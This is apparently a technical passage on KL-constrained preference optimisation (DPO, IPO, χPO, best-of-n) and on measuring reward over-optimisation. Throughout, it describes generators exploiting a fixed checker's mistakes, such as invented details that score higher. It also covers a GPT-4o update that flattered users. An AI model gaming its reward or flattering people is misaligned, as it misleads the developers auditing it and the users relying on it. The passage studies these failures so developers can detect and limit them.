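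With human labellers this can happen by accident. If people prefer one output 80% of the time and three of them compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three pick it. More human labels would correct the estimate, but more labels from a deterministic checker would not, because it gives the same verdict every time. In the earlier example where good text, poor text and an exploit score 1, 0 and 5, the optimal policy under the KL constraint at β = 1 wrote the exploit 0.6% of the time. If DPO trained to convergence on every possible pair from that example, the policy would write only the exploit at any β.

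Real training stops long before convergence, and until then a larger β makes the gap grow more slowly. If one weight controls the gap and plain gradient descent adjusts it, the gap eventually grows by (log 2)/β each time the number of steps doubles. That is 6.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.4 nats at β = 0.5. The divergence at the end of a run therefore depends on both β and the length of the run.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the unanimous labels and keeps its scores finite. A fixed checker's graded scores are already finite, so the problem arises only when they are converted to wins and losses. One remedy is to keep the scores and use them to label each pair with the probability that one text beats the other. The exploit would then beat good text with probability σ(4), or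 98.2%. With enough pairs, DPO would return to the KL-constrained optimum, which still includes 24.6% exploits at β = 0.5 because the labels preserve the exploit's four-point lead.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the reply that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The gap now has a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. If a pair's gap has reached 20 nats, IPO pushes it back toward the target. In the two-output example, IPO writes the winner 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference model. The team also trained both methods on three outputs with a fixed ranking. DPO converged to the top output at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

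IPO also limits the advantage of a high-scoring exploit, because it optimises an output's average win rate against the sampled outputs, which cannot exceed 1 however high the checker scores it. In the example with good text, poor text and an exploit, the exploit wins almost always and good text wins 55% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The exploit's lead over good text shrinks from 4 to 0.45, while good text keeps a lead of 0.50 over poor text. At β = 0.1, the optimum has 98.9% good text and 1.0% exploits. At β = 0.05, the exploit reaches 47%, so IPO can still over-optimise, but it removes nearly all the poor text first.

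### Outputs outside the pairs

Both losses depend only on the listed outputs. In the forum post example, the reference model gives the accurate summary a probability of 0.60, the vague one 0.39 and the garbled one 0.01. Suppose the data contain one pair, in which the accurate summary is preferred to the vague one.

| | Accurate | Vague | Garbled | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
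| Generator B | 0.094 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 3.86 |

The accurate summary is 18.8 times as likely as the vague one under both generators, so DPO gives them the same loss at every β, and so does IPO. A real KL penalty would be twelve times as large for generator B as for the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix, showing that IPO has infinitely many solutions if the pairs leave out an output that the reference model can produce. For real text, the pairs always leave out nearly all such outputs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise objects that IPO controls the ratio within a pair without keeping either output's probability near its reference value.

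The loss permits generator B but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training often moves in that direction. They study *likelihood displacement*, in which the winner's probability falls during training. The gap still widens because the loser's probability falls faster, and the lost probability goes to other outputs. In their simplest experiment, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers.

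| Model | Trained to prefer | Winner's probability | Among the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the change is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, some of it moved to words with a different or even opposite meaning. The two words in each of these three pairs have similar meanings.

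A language model represents each word by a vector and picks the next word by comparing these vectors with its internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. When the two words are similar, most of their shared meaning cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with the winner and may point towards "Yes".

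Razin and colleagues then tested safety training, with an automatic judge as the checker. They drew two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself, and the judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, and the models moved probability away from both.

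This failure can happen even if the checker makes no errors. An audit of the winners would have found mostly good refusals, so finding the problem would require auditing the trained generator's own outputs.

The team derived a score from the model's internal states to find the harmful pairs. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of those states over the winner and the loser, the score is ⟨*H*⁺, *H*⁻⟩ − ‖*H*⁺‖², and a high value means the model represents the two responses similarly. On a general preference dataset, training on groups of pairs with higher scores lowered the winners' probabilities more, while the number of edits separating the two texts barely predicted the drop. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards the winner's probability also prevented the drop, but raised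 refusal rates less.

With a fixed checker, a precaution that takes less computation is to discard pairs whose scores are close, since their labels are weak evidence of which text is better. *OffSeeker* removes exact ties, and a minimum margin would remove near ties too. A margin would not remove an exploit that scores far above the text it is paired with. Similar scores also only roughly indicate similar text, so a margin cannot fully replace the measure based on internal states.

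### Over-optimisation with a fixed set of pairs

In DPO, as in reinforcement learning, quality rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the two responses in a pair once it passes a threshold. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β. As their measure of true quality, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

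As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, although they had not yet seen any pair twice. The 1B model diverged furthest and started to decline almost at once. IPO reached lower divergences than DPO at the same settings, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits the argument about unlimited gaps and extends the evidence for IPO from three-output examples to language models. For every method, a smaller β led to a larger final divergence, as expected if β slows the growth of the gap in runs of limited length.

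The team fitted the win rates with a curve first used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. This curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in *d* did about as well, so the results support a hump-shaped curve in the square root of the divergence but don't show that this formula is the right one.

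Length was an obvious possible cause of the decline in quality, because DPO amplifies any preference for long answers in its data. To test this, the team trained the 2.8B model with a length penalty. The penalty changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but quality still peaked and fell, and the decline may have been steeper. At low divergences, the model with the penalty did worse than the one without it. A length penalty leaves the generator free to exploit other features, and it doesn't constrain the probabilities of outputs outside the preference data. The team showed the second problem in a separate, small artificial task with a single preference pair, where DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the pair.

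They also looked for a useful warning in the training log and found none. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking winners was clearly related to the win rate. The winner's probability fell during both the early improvement and the later decline, so that fall was not a reliable warning either. Razin and colleagues likewise expect displacement to be harmless in much general training. Sampling the trained generator gives more direct evidence, because developers can audit the outputs and average their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence.

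These experiments used human preference data and fairly small models, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of quality. To address the decline, later work has mostly strengthened the penalty or replaced the fixed set of pairs with fresh ones.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. It grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a generator can move far into text that the data barely cover at little cost. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. If we penalise the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence and set the derivative to zero as before, the score becomes

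$$r(x,y)=\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{constant}$$

The constant cancels within a pair, as *Z* does in DPO. The change takes one line of code, which replaces each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

The difference is easiest to see at the exact optimum for the example in which the exploit scores 5.

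| β | Good text, KL only | Exploit, KL only | Good text, with χ² | Exploit, with χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 0.6% | 94.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | <0.1% | >99.9% | 99.6% | 0.38% |

Under the KL penalty, the exploit's advantage grows exponentially as β falls. With the chi-squared term, its share grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so the generator can stop producing nearly all the poor text long before the exploit becomes a problem. The chi-squared term protects less against exploits that are more common at the start. If the exploit started at 1% of outputs, with 90% good text and 9% poor text, it would reach about 14% at β = 0.25.

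Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about data. Take any generator π\* that we would like to match. The number of pairs that χPO needs grows with

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In the example, *C* is 1.1 for a generator that writes only the good text and 10,000 for one that writes only the exploit. χPO can therefore compete with any generator whose outputs the data cover well. Methods without this property generally need data that cover every generator training might produce, including bad ones. Huang and colleagues show that adding a supervised term to DPO does not provide the same guarantee for realistic models, even though such a term helped in the refusal experiment.

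The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded scores. With scores between 0 and 5, even the best output must lose to the worst at least 0.7% of the time. With a deterministic checker, the best output never loses to the worst, so χPO's loss would keep pushing the losing output's probability towards zero. The team proves that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee without the Bradley–Terry model, although a version of χPO that repeatedly plays against itself achieves a weaker one.

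A more basic limitation is that the guarantee concerns the score behind the labels. When people label the pairs, that score represents their preferences, and the theorem addresses errors from having too few comparisons. But if a fixed checker labels them, the score is the checker's own, so more data would teach the generator to satisfy the checker more accurately, including where the checker is wrong. The chi-squared penalty still helps against a rare exploit, as the table shows, but that benefit comes from limiting how far the generator moves from the reference model, not from the theorem.

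### Offline and on-policy pairs

The other response to over-optimisation is to keep the pairs up to date. *Offline* DPO trains on pairs collected in advance, whereas *on-policy* pairs come from the generator in training or a recent copy of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the fully online version. At each step, the current generator produces several responses, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied to the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. Iterative DPO, also called semi-online, does this in larger batches.

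Fresh pairs usually give better results. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which iterative DPO was much stronger than offline DPO. It also cites one in which iterative DPO could beat the fully online version when the developers updated the reference model more often. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), the iterative version consistently beat the offline ones across model sizes.

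Part of the advantage may come from having a separate scorer, even when the scorer learns from the same pairs as offline DPO and so has no extra information about people's preferences. *Towards Bridging the Gap* found that a separate preference model, started from the same checkpoint, distinguished good responses from bad ones better than DPO's implicit reward did.

One reason, according to Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, is that the implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising it for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase. A separate reward model scores the model's internal representation of the whole response, which paraphrases tend to share. Across six language models, implicit rewards were often less accurate than separate reward models, both on new responses like those in the training data and on paraphrased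 or translated versions of the test responses. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, implicit rewards were at least as accurate. The errors on reworded responses matter for DPO because the generator's wording changes during training.

A fixed checker already gives the developer a separate scorer, which can label new outputs throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that frequent labelling adds computation and annotation costs, and its compromise is to generate a batch of on-policy pairs before training. If the checker is a simple rule that costs little to run, the main expense is generating the responses. For long tasks, that expense can be reason enough to train offline, and it is the reason *OffSeeker* gives for training its research agents that way.

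On-policy pairs also partly correct likelihood displacement. If training moves probability to bad outputs outside the pairs, the next batch will contain some of them, and the checker can mark them as losers if it detects that they are bad. If it accepts them, they become winners, and the next round reinforces them. Offline pairs contain only the few examples of a rare exploit that the reference model wrote, while on-policy pairs contain more as the exploit spreads, as in reinforcement learning. Better average results with on-policy pairs are therefore weak evidence that they are safe to use when the checker has systematic faults.

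Training in batches at least allows an audit before each new round. A trusted judge can examine a sample of the winners, especially those with the highest scores, and the developers can fix the checker or remove the exploit before the generator trains on it. They also have to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest generator each round. Replacing it weakens the constraint every time, as reference resets do in reinforcement learning.

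## Choosing how far to optimise

The checker's own score is a poor guide to how far to optimise the generator. The most direct evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, because people judged the results. As the KL constraint loosened, labellers found that the summaries got better and then worse, while the reward model predicted further improvement. A developer who chose β by the reward model's score would have optimised far beyond the point where labellers rated the summaries highest.

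Stopping optimisation at a good point makes a large difference. When a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser was trained against a later reward model, labellers preferred its summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model about ten times larger. But mapping the whole curve in detail with human ratings would take too much labour. Each point needs new summaries and new comparisons, and labelling the training data alone took thousands of hours.

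### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve cheaply by using a large reward model instead of people. They treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. Each proxy then served as a fixed checker, either for best-of-*n* or for reinforcement learning with PPO, and the gold model scored the results.

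The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set the gold score to zero at the start. Two simple curves then fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-*n* and the second for reinforcement learning. β_bon and β_RL are fitted constants, distinct from the KL coefficient β, that measure how strongly over-optimisation lowers the curve. This effect weakened smoothly as the proxy grew, while α_RL hardly changed. Generator size mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

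Noise in the proxy's score does not explain the decline. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point from the proxy would bring an average improvement of

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise varied as much as quality does, half of every gain in proxy score would be a real gain in quality, however far the optimisation went. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

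The gold model only approximates human judgement. One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though a person would probably prefer the sponge. The experiment measures how a small reward model departs from a larger one, so it can't detect mistakes that both models make. Scores for a single question can also be erratic, as they are here, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

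### Where the curves peak

The derivative of the best-of-*n* curve is α_bon − 2β_bon*d*. Setting it to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α_RL − β_RL log *d* − β_RL, so

$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}}-1\right),\qquad R^*=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

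If we measure distance as a fraction *x* of its value at the peak, the constants cancel. The share of the peak gain is then 2*x* − *x*² for best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − log *x*) for reinforcement learning. The table converts *x* back into KL.

| KL, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
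| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Both peaks are fairly flat, so a developer doesn't need to hit them exactly. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses less of the gain than stopping at double, which is a reason to err on the low side. The whole gain is gone at four times the ideal KL for best-of-*n*, and at *e*² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

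The formula for reinforcement learning is unreliable for predicting the peak before a run, because the peak's position depends exponentially on the fitted constants. If α_RL is 1, the peak is at 106 nats when β_RL is 0.30 but at 58 nats when β_RL is 0.33, so overestimating β_RL by 10% nearly halves the predicted position. The formula is also unreliable close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, as Gao and colleagues point out.

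### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-*n* has no training run in which to measure the divergence, so researchers usually calculate it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking the reference model's outputs by score. Let *u* be an output's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference model, *u* is uniformly distributed. The highest of *n* independent draws has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-*n* makes an output of rank *u* that many times as likely as the reference model does. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, and that average is −1/*n*.

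The divergence is 5.91 nats for *n* = 1,000 and 10.00 for *n* = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4.1 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 samples. The curve agreed with the new results, which they had not used to choose its form.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the *n* samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, as is usual for long text. It can be far too high when there are few distinct outputs or many tied scores. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs and the checker prefers one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as *n*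 increases. The same happens with a pass-or-fail checker that accepts half of all outputs, if the system breaks ties at random.

KL values for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that reinforcement learning reached about ten times the KL of best-of-*n* in the gold-model experiments. Best-of-*n* stays close to the reference model and changes the output only by selecting on the score. PPO moves the generator step by step, and some of that movement is unrelated to the score. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

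Best-of-*n* is also much safer against a rare exploit than its KL value suggests, because it makes no output more than *n* times as likely. With *n* = 1,000, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 outputs can reach at most 9.5%. Limiting only the KL to the same value, 5.91 nats, would allow up to 72%, by the bound derived earlier. A developer who finds the best KL for best-of-*n* should therefore not use that value for a reinforcement-learning run.

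### The penalty as early stopping

Most of the gold-model experiments had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the run level off at a smaller KL, like stopping an unpenalised run early. But the proxy score at a given KL was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger.

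This is compatible with the theory. The optimum under a KL penalty has the highest checker score available at its KL, but the derivation does not involve true quality. A more efficient search for checker score can achieve its extra gains by exploiting the checker's mistakes. However, the team saw some evidence that the result is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. It also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the drift from the initial model, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

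Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may take more steps. This contradicts the measurement, but both could be right for different training settings. Testing that would require runs with matched KL and an independent audit.

Later experiments have not settled the question, but they show that KL alone doesn't determine true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that estimates which outputs resemble the reward model's training data. The KL-penalised generators started to over-optimise at smaller divergences, while the other method kept improving the gold score at larger ones. This is because a fixed limit on distance from the reference model allows some text that the reward model cannot judge and excludes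 some that it can.

Ackermann and colleagues likewise report better results from penalising the size of the training gradient than from a KL penalty. But in their experiment with a language-model judge and school mathematics, the larger model finished with 55.5% accuracy with the KL penalty and 1.9% without it. These figures come from the ends of the runs. An unpenalised run might have done just as well if someone had stopped it before it collapsed, so the result does not refute the early-stopping account.

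*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a smaller KL budget still leaves the generator optimising the wrong objective. That is true, but the budget is still useful because a penalised run tends to settle at some divergence, which gives the developers time to examine it. Early stopping, by contrast, works only if somebody audits the run in progress, because an unpenalised generator otherwise continues to drift.

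### How much improvement the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that this generally held, but they found no simple formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as much data helped, but training for four passes over the same data did not.

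Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. They imagine a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the responses relevant. The developers have *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*. Then

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

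The bound combines two limits. The first is the familiar σ√(2*K*), which holds however good the checker is. The second comes from the data, because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those brings no improvement on average. The most the generator can do is pick the best of the 2*pM* relevant responses, and the best of *N* normally distributed values exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log *N*). The exact bound has 1 + 2*pM* because the data may contain no relevant response.

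To use the formula, we need a value for *p*, which nobody can measure directly. It describes how much the comparisons for some prompts reveal about others. Taking *p* = 0.01 purely as an illustration gives these limits:

| Comparisons (*M*) | log(1 + 2*pM*), in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 4,800 | 4.6 | 3.0σ |
| 38,400 | 6.6 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

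With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is log 6,001, or about 8.7 nats. A budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise the bound further, and a smaller one may not make full use of the data. Extra data adds little, since 500 times as many comparisons less than double the largest possible gain. Because *p* is uncertain and each factor of ten in it moves the limit by up to 2.3 nats, the result is a starting point for a search rather than a final setting.

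The team tested how the gain depends on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* selection could reach at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. A line in log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log *M*) was clearer for the larger proxies. The data therefore strongly support the conclusion that the gain grows very slowly with *M*, but the square root is less certain.

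In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a generator, and they again used the gold model in place of people. Since PPO can increase KL through changes that do not affect the score, a reinforcement-learning run may need far more than 8.7 nats to get the same improvement.

The bound also cannot be used to predict when quality will fall, because it only limits the gain. Quality never falls in the construction the team uses to show that such gains are achievable. Their ideal checker scores each response by its expected true quality given the comparisons, so a response that appears in no comparison gets the average score. The average checker score then equals the average true quality, so more optimisation does no harm. Real reward models sometimes give very high scores to text unlike anything in their data, and finding where that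 begins to outweigh the improvement requires an audit.

### What a tight or loose constraint costs

A tight constraint reduces accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studied language models that learn to produce valid paths in planning problems. Their answers kept getting less varied during training when there was no KL term. Adding one preserved more variety but made the models less accurate on the training problems. The analysis suggests why findings on the penalty conflict and why researchers disagree about dropping it in RLVR. A capable reference model has useful alternatives worth preserving, but a weak one has to change a great deal before it performs well.

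A loose constraint makes the wording less natural and the outputs less varied. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), earlier research found that RLHF with PPO made summaries more alike, both for the same post and across posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had included the KL term partly to prevent this. Korbak and colleagues' argument about distribution collapse explains the pressure towards similar outputs, which exists even when the checker makes no mistakes.

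*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this loss. A small language model, GPT-2, rewrites a short description such as "A boat sails on a lake" into a longer prompt for an image generator, and fixed automatic scorers rate the resulting pictures. After reinforcement learning, the model mostly added similar endings made of stock phrases, such as "highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art, sharp focus". The team then wrote a simple rule that attached the most common endings to every description. The rule scored higher than the trained model on two of four test sets.

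The table shows the results with two other image scorers. Variety is the average distance between 16 rewrites of the same description, measured on numerical representations of their meaning.

| | Score, ImageReward | Variety | Score, HPSv2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| PAG, the team's method | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

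Reinforcement learning removed most of the variety and improved the scores little or not at all. The scores slightly understate its benefit, because each one is the best of the 16 rewrites, which favours a model with more varied output. PAG tries to sample from the KL-constrained optimum instead of maximising the score directly, and includes several techniques to keep training from collapsing.

Yun and colleagues then trained PAG with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Performance was similar over most of this range, which suggests that a sweep can be coarse. When β was too small, however, variety collapsed and the score was also poor, so the low end of the range had no advantage in this task. The experiment covered one small model and one method, so the particular values of β will not carry over.

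A KL penalty of ordinary strength may not be enough to preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model that could solve database problems in five styles and was trained using GRPO with the usual KL term. After training, most of the 32 answers sampled per question were in a single style. This fits the earlier point that the usual KL direction penalises lost variety only lightly. If the five styles had been equally common, dropping four of them would have raised the KL divergence by log 5, or 1.6 nats, which at β = 0.01 is a penalty of 0.016 points of reward. The swapped divergence preserved the styles much better, but as the calculation for GRPO showed, it can be far weaker against a rare exploit with a very high score.

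More variety is not always better either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they should resemble. Where developers have good human answers to the same prompts, the sensible target is therefore the variety of those answers.

### Finding the peak for a particular run

Developers cannot locate the peak from theory, so they have to measure it. They can start with several runs that differ only in β, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and add one without a penalty if they have enough compute. The values should be far enough apart that the runs end at clearly different divergences. The right range depends on the scale of the checker's scores and on how the code applies the penalty, so a short trial run can help them choose it.

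Each run should save a checkpoint, a copy of the generator, at evenly spaced values of KL from the original reference model. Runs that use the same values can be compared at equal KL. The spacing depends on the length of the outputs, because log-ratios add up over tokens. Two nats might suit a short summary, while a long chain of reasoning may need much wider intervals. A few extra checkpoints near the start are useful because quality often changes fastest there.

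In the audit that comes next, the generator answers the same set of new prompts at each checkpoint, and trusted judges compare its answers with the reference model's without knowing which is which. Human judges need to be trained and checked. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so even careful people often disagree about close cases. Judges may also favour longer answers, so it is fairer to compare answers of similar length. Controlling for length reduced the summariser's preference rate by about 5 points.

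A cheaper check is to train two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimise against one and score the results with both. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment of this kind with two 52-billion-parameter models. If the second model's score stops rising while the first model's continues to rise, the generator is exploiting something peculiar to the first model. But the same labellers produced both halves of the data, so the two models will share any bias those labellers had. The method is therefore useful for choosing which checkpoints to audit but is a poor substitute for the audit.

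The judges also need room to report problems that nobody anticipated. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that agreed with and praised users excessively, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Standard tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers remarked that it "felt off", but no test before release measured flattery. An audit based only on which answers users preferred would have approved the update.

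The developers can then plot audited quality against KL, with one line for each β, and add the checker's score and a measure of variety to the same chart. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* contains a similar plot, made by varying the penalty coefficient, but its vertical axis is the reward model's score. That is enough to compare two training algorithms, which was the plot's purpose, but it doesn't show where true quality peaks. If the lines for audited quality coincide, the penalty has the same effect as early stopping, and a single run is enough for the next search. If one value of β gives better quality at the same KL, the developers should use that value.

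Estimating the peak from the chart requires allowing for sampling error. With 400 independent comparisons and a win rate of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, and for the difference between two such checkpoints it is about 7 points, so an apparent rise from 65% to 68% could easily be noise. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves these margins. Fitting a smooth curve through all the checkpoints also helps, because every checkpoint then contributes to the estimate of the peak.

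When several checkpoints are too close to separate, the one with the smallest KL is the best choice. It usually keeps more of the reference model's variety, and optimising too far tends to do more harm than stopping too early. The chosen checkpoint then needs a second audit on fresh prompts, because the highest of many noisy results is partly due to luck. It also helps to check output quality separately for each type of prompt, because the average can still be rising after the generator has begun to exploit the checker on the hardest tenth of the prompts.

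Developers can use the KL at the chosen checkpoint as the budget for later runs of the same kind. Audited quality may peak at a different KL with a new checker, reference model, training method or mix of prompts, so they have to measure the peak again after any of these changes. If audited quality is still rising at the last mark, they can extend the runs. If it falls from the first mark onwards in every run, adjusting β will not help, and they need to improve the checker.

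## Exploits that a KL constraint does not stop

Sometimes no value of β gives a generator better than the reference model, or the KL in the training log stays low while an exploit spreads. In these cases, one of the assumptions behind the constraint is false. The case for a KL constraint is a short argument:

1. The reference model writes acceptable text.
2. The checker scores such text reliably.
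3. A generator with a low KL divergence from the reference model writes similar text.

If all three claims are true, a higher score at a low KL is a real improvement.

### Exploits that are common in the reference model

Suppose that 30% of the reference model's summaries contain an invented detail, 60% are good and 10% are poor. The checker gives 2 points to summaries with an invented detail, because they look more specific, 1 point to good ones and 0 to poor ones. The formula for the KL-constrained optimum gives these shares:

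| β | Good | Poor | Invented detail | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 57.2% | 7.8% | 35.0% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 41.3% | 2.5% | 56.2% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 0.5% | 78.3% | 0.52 |
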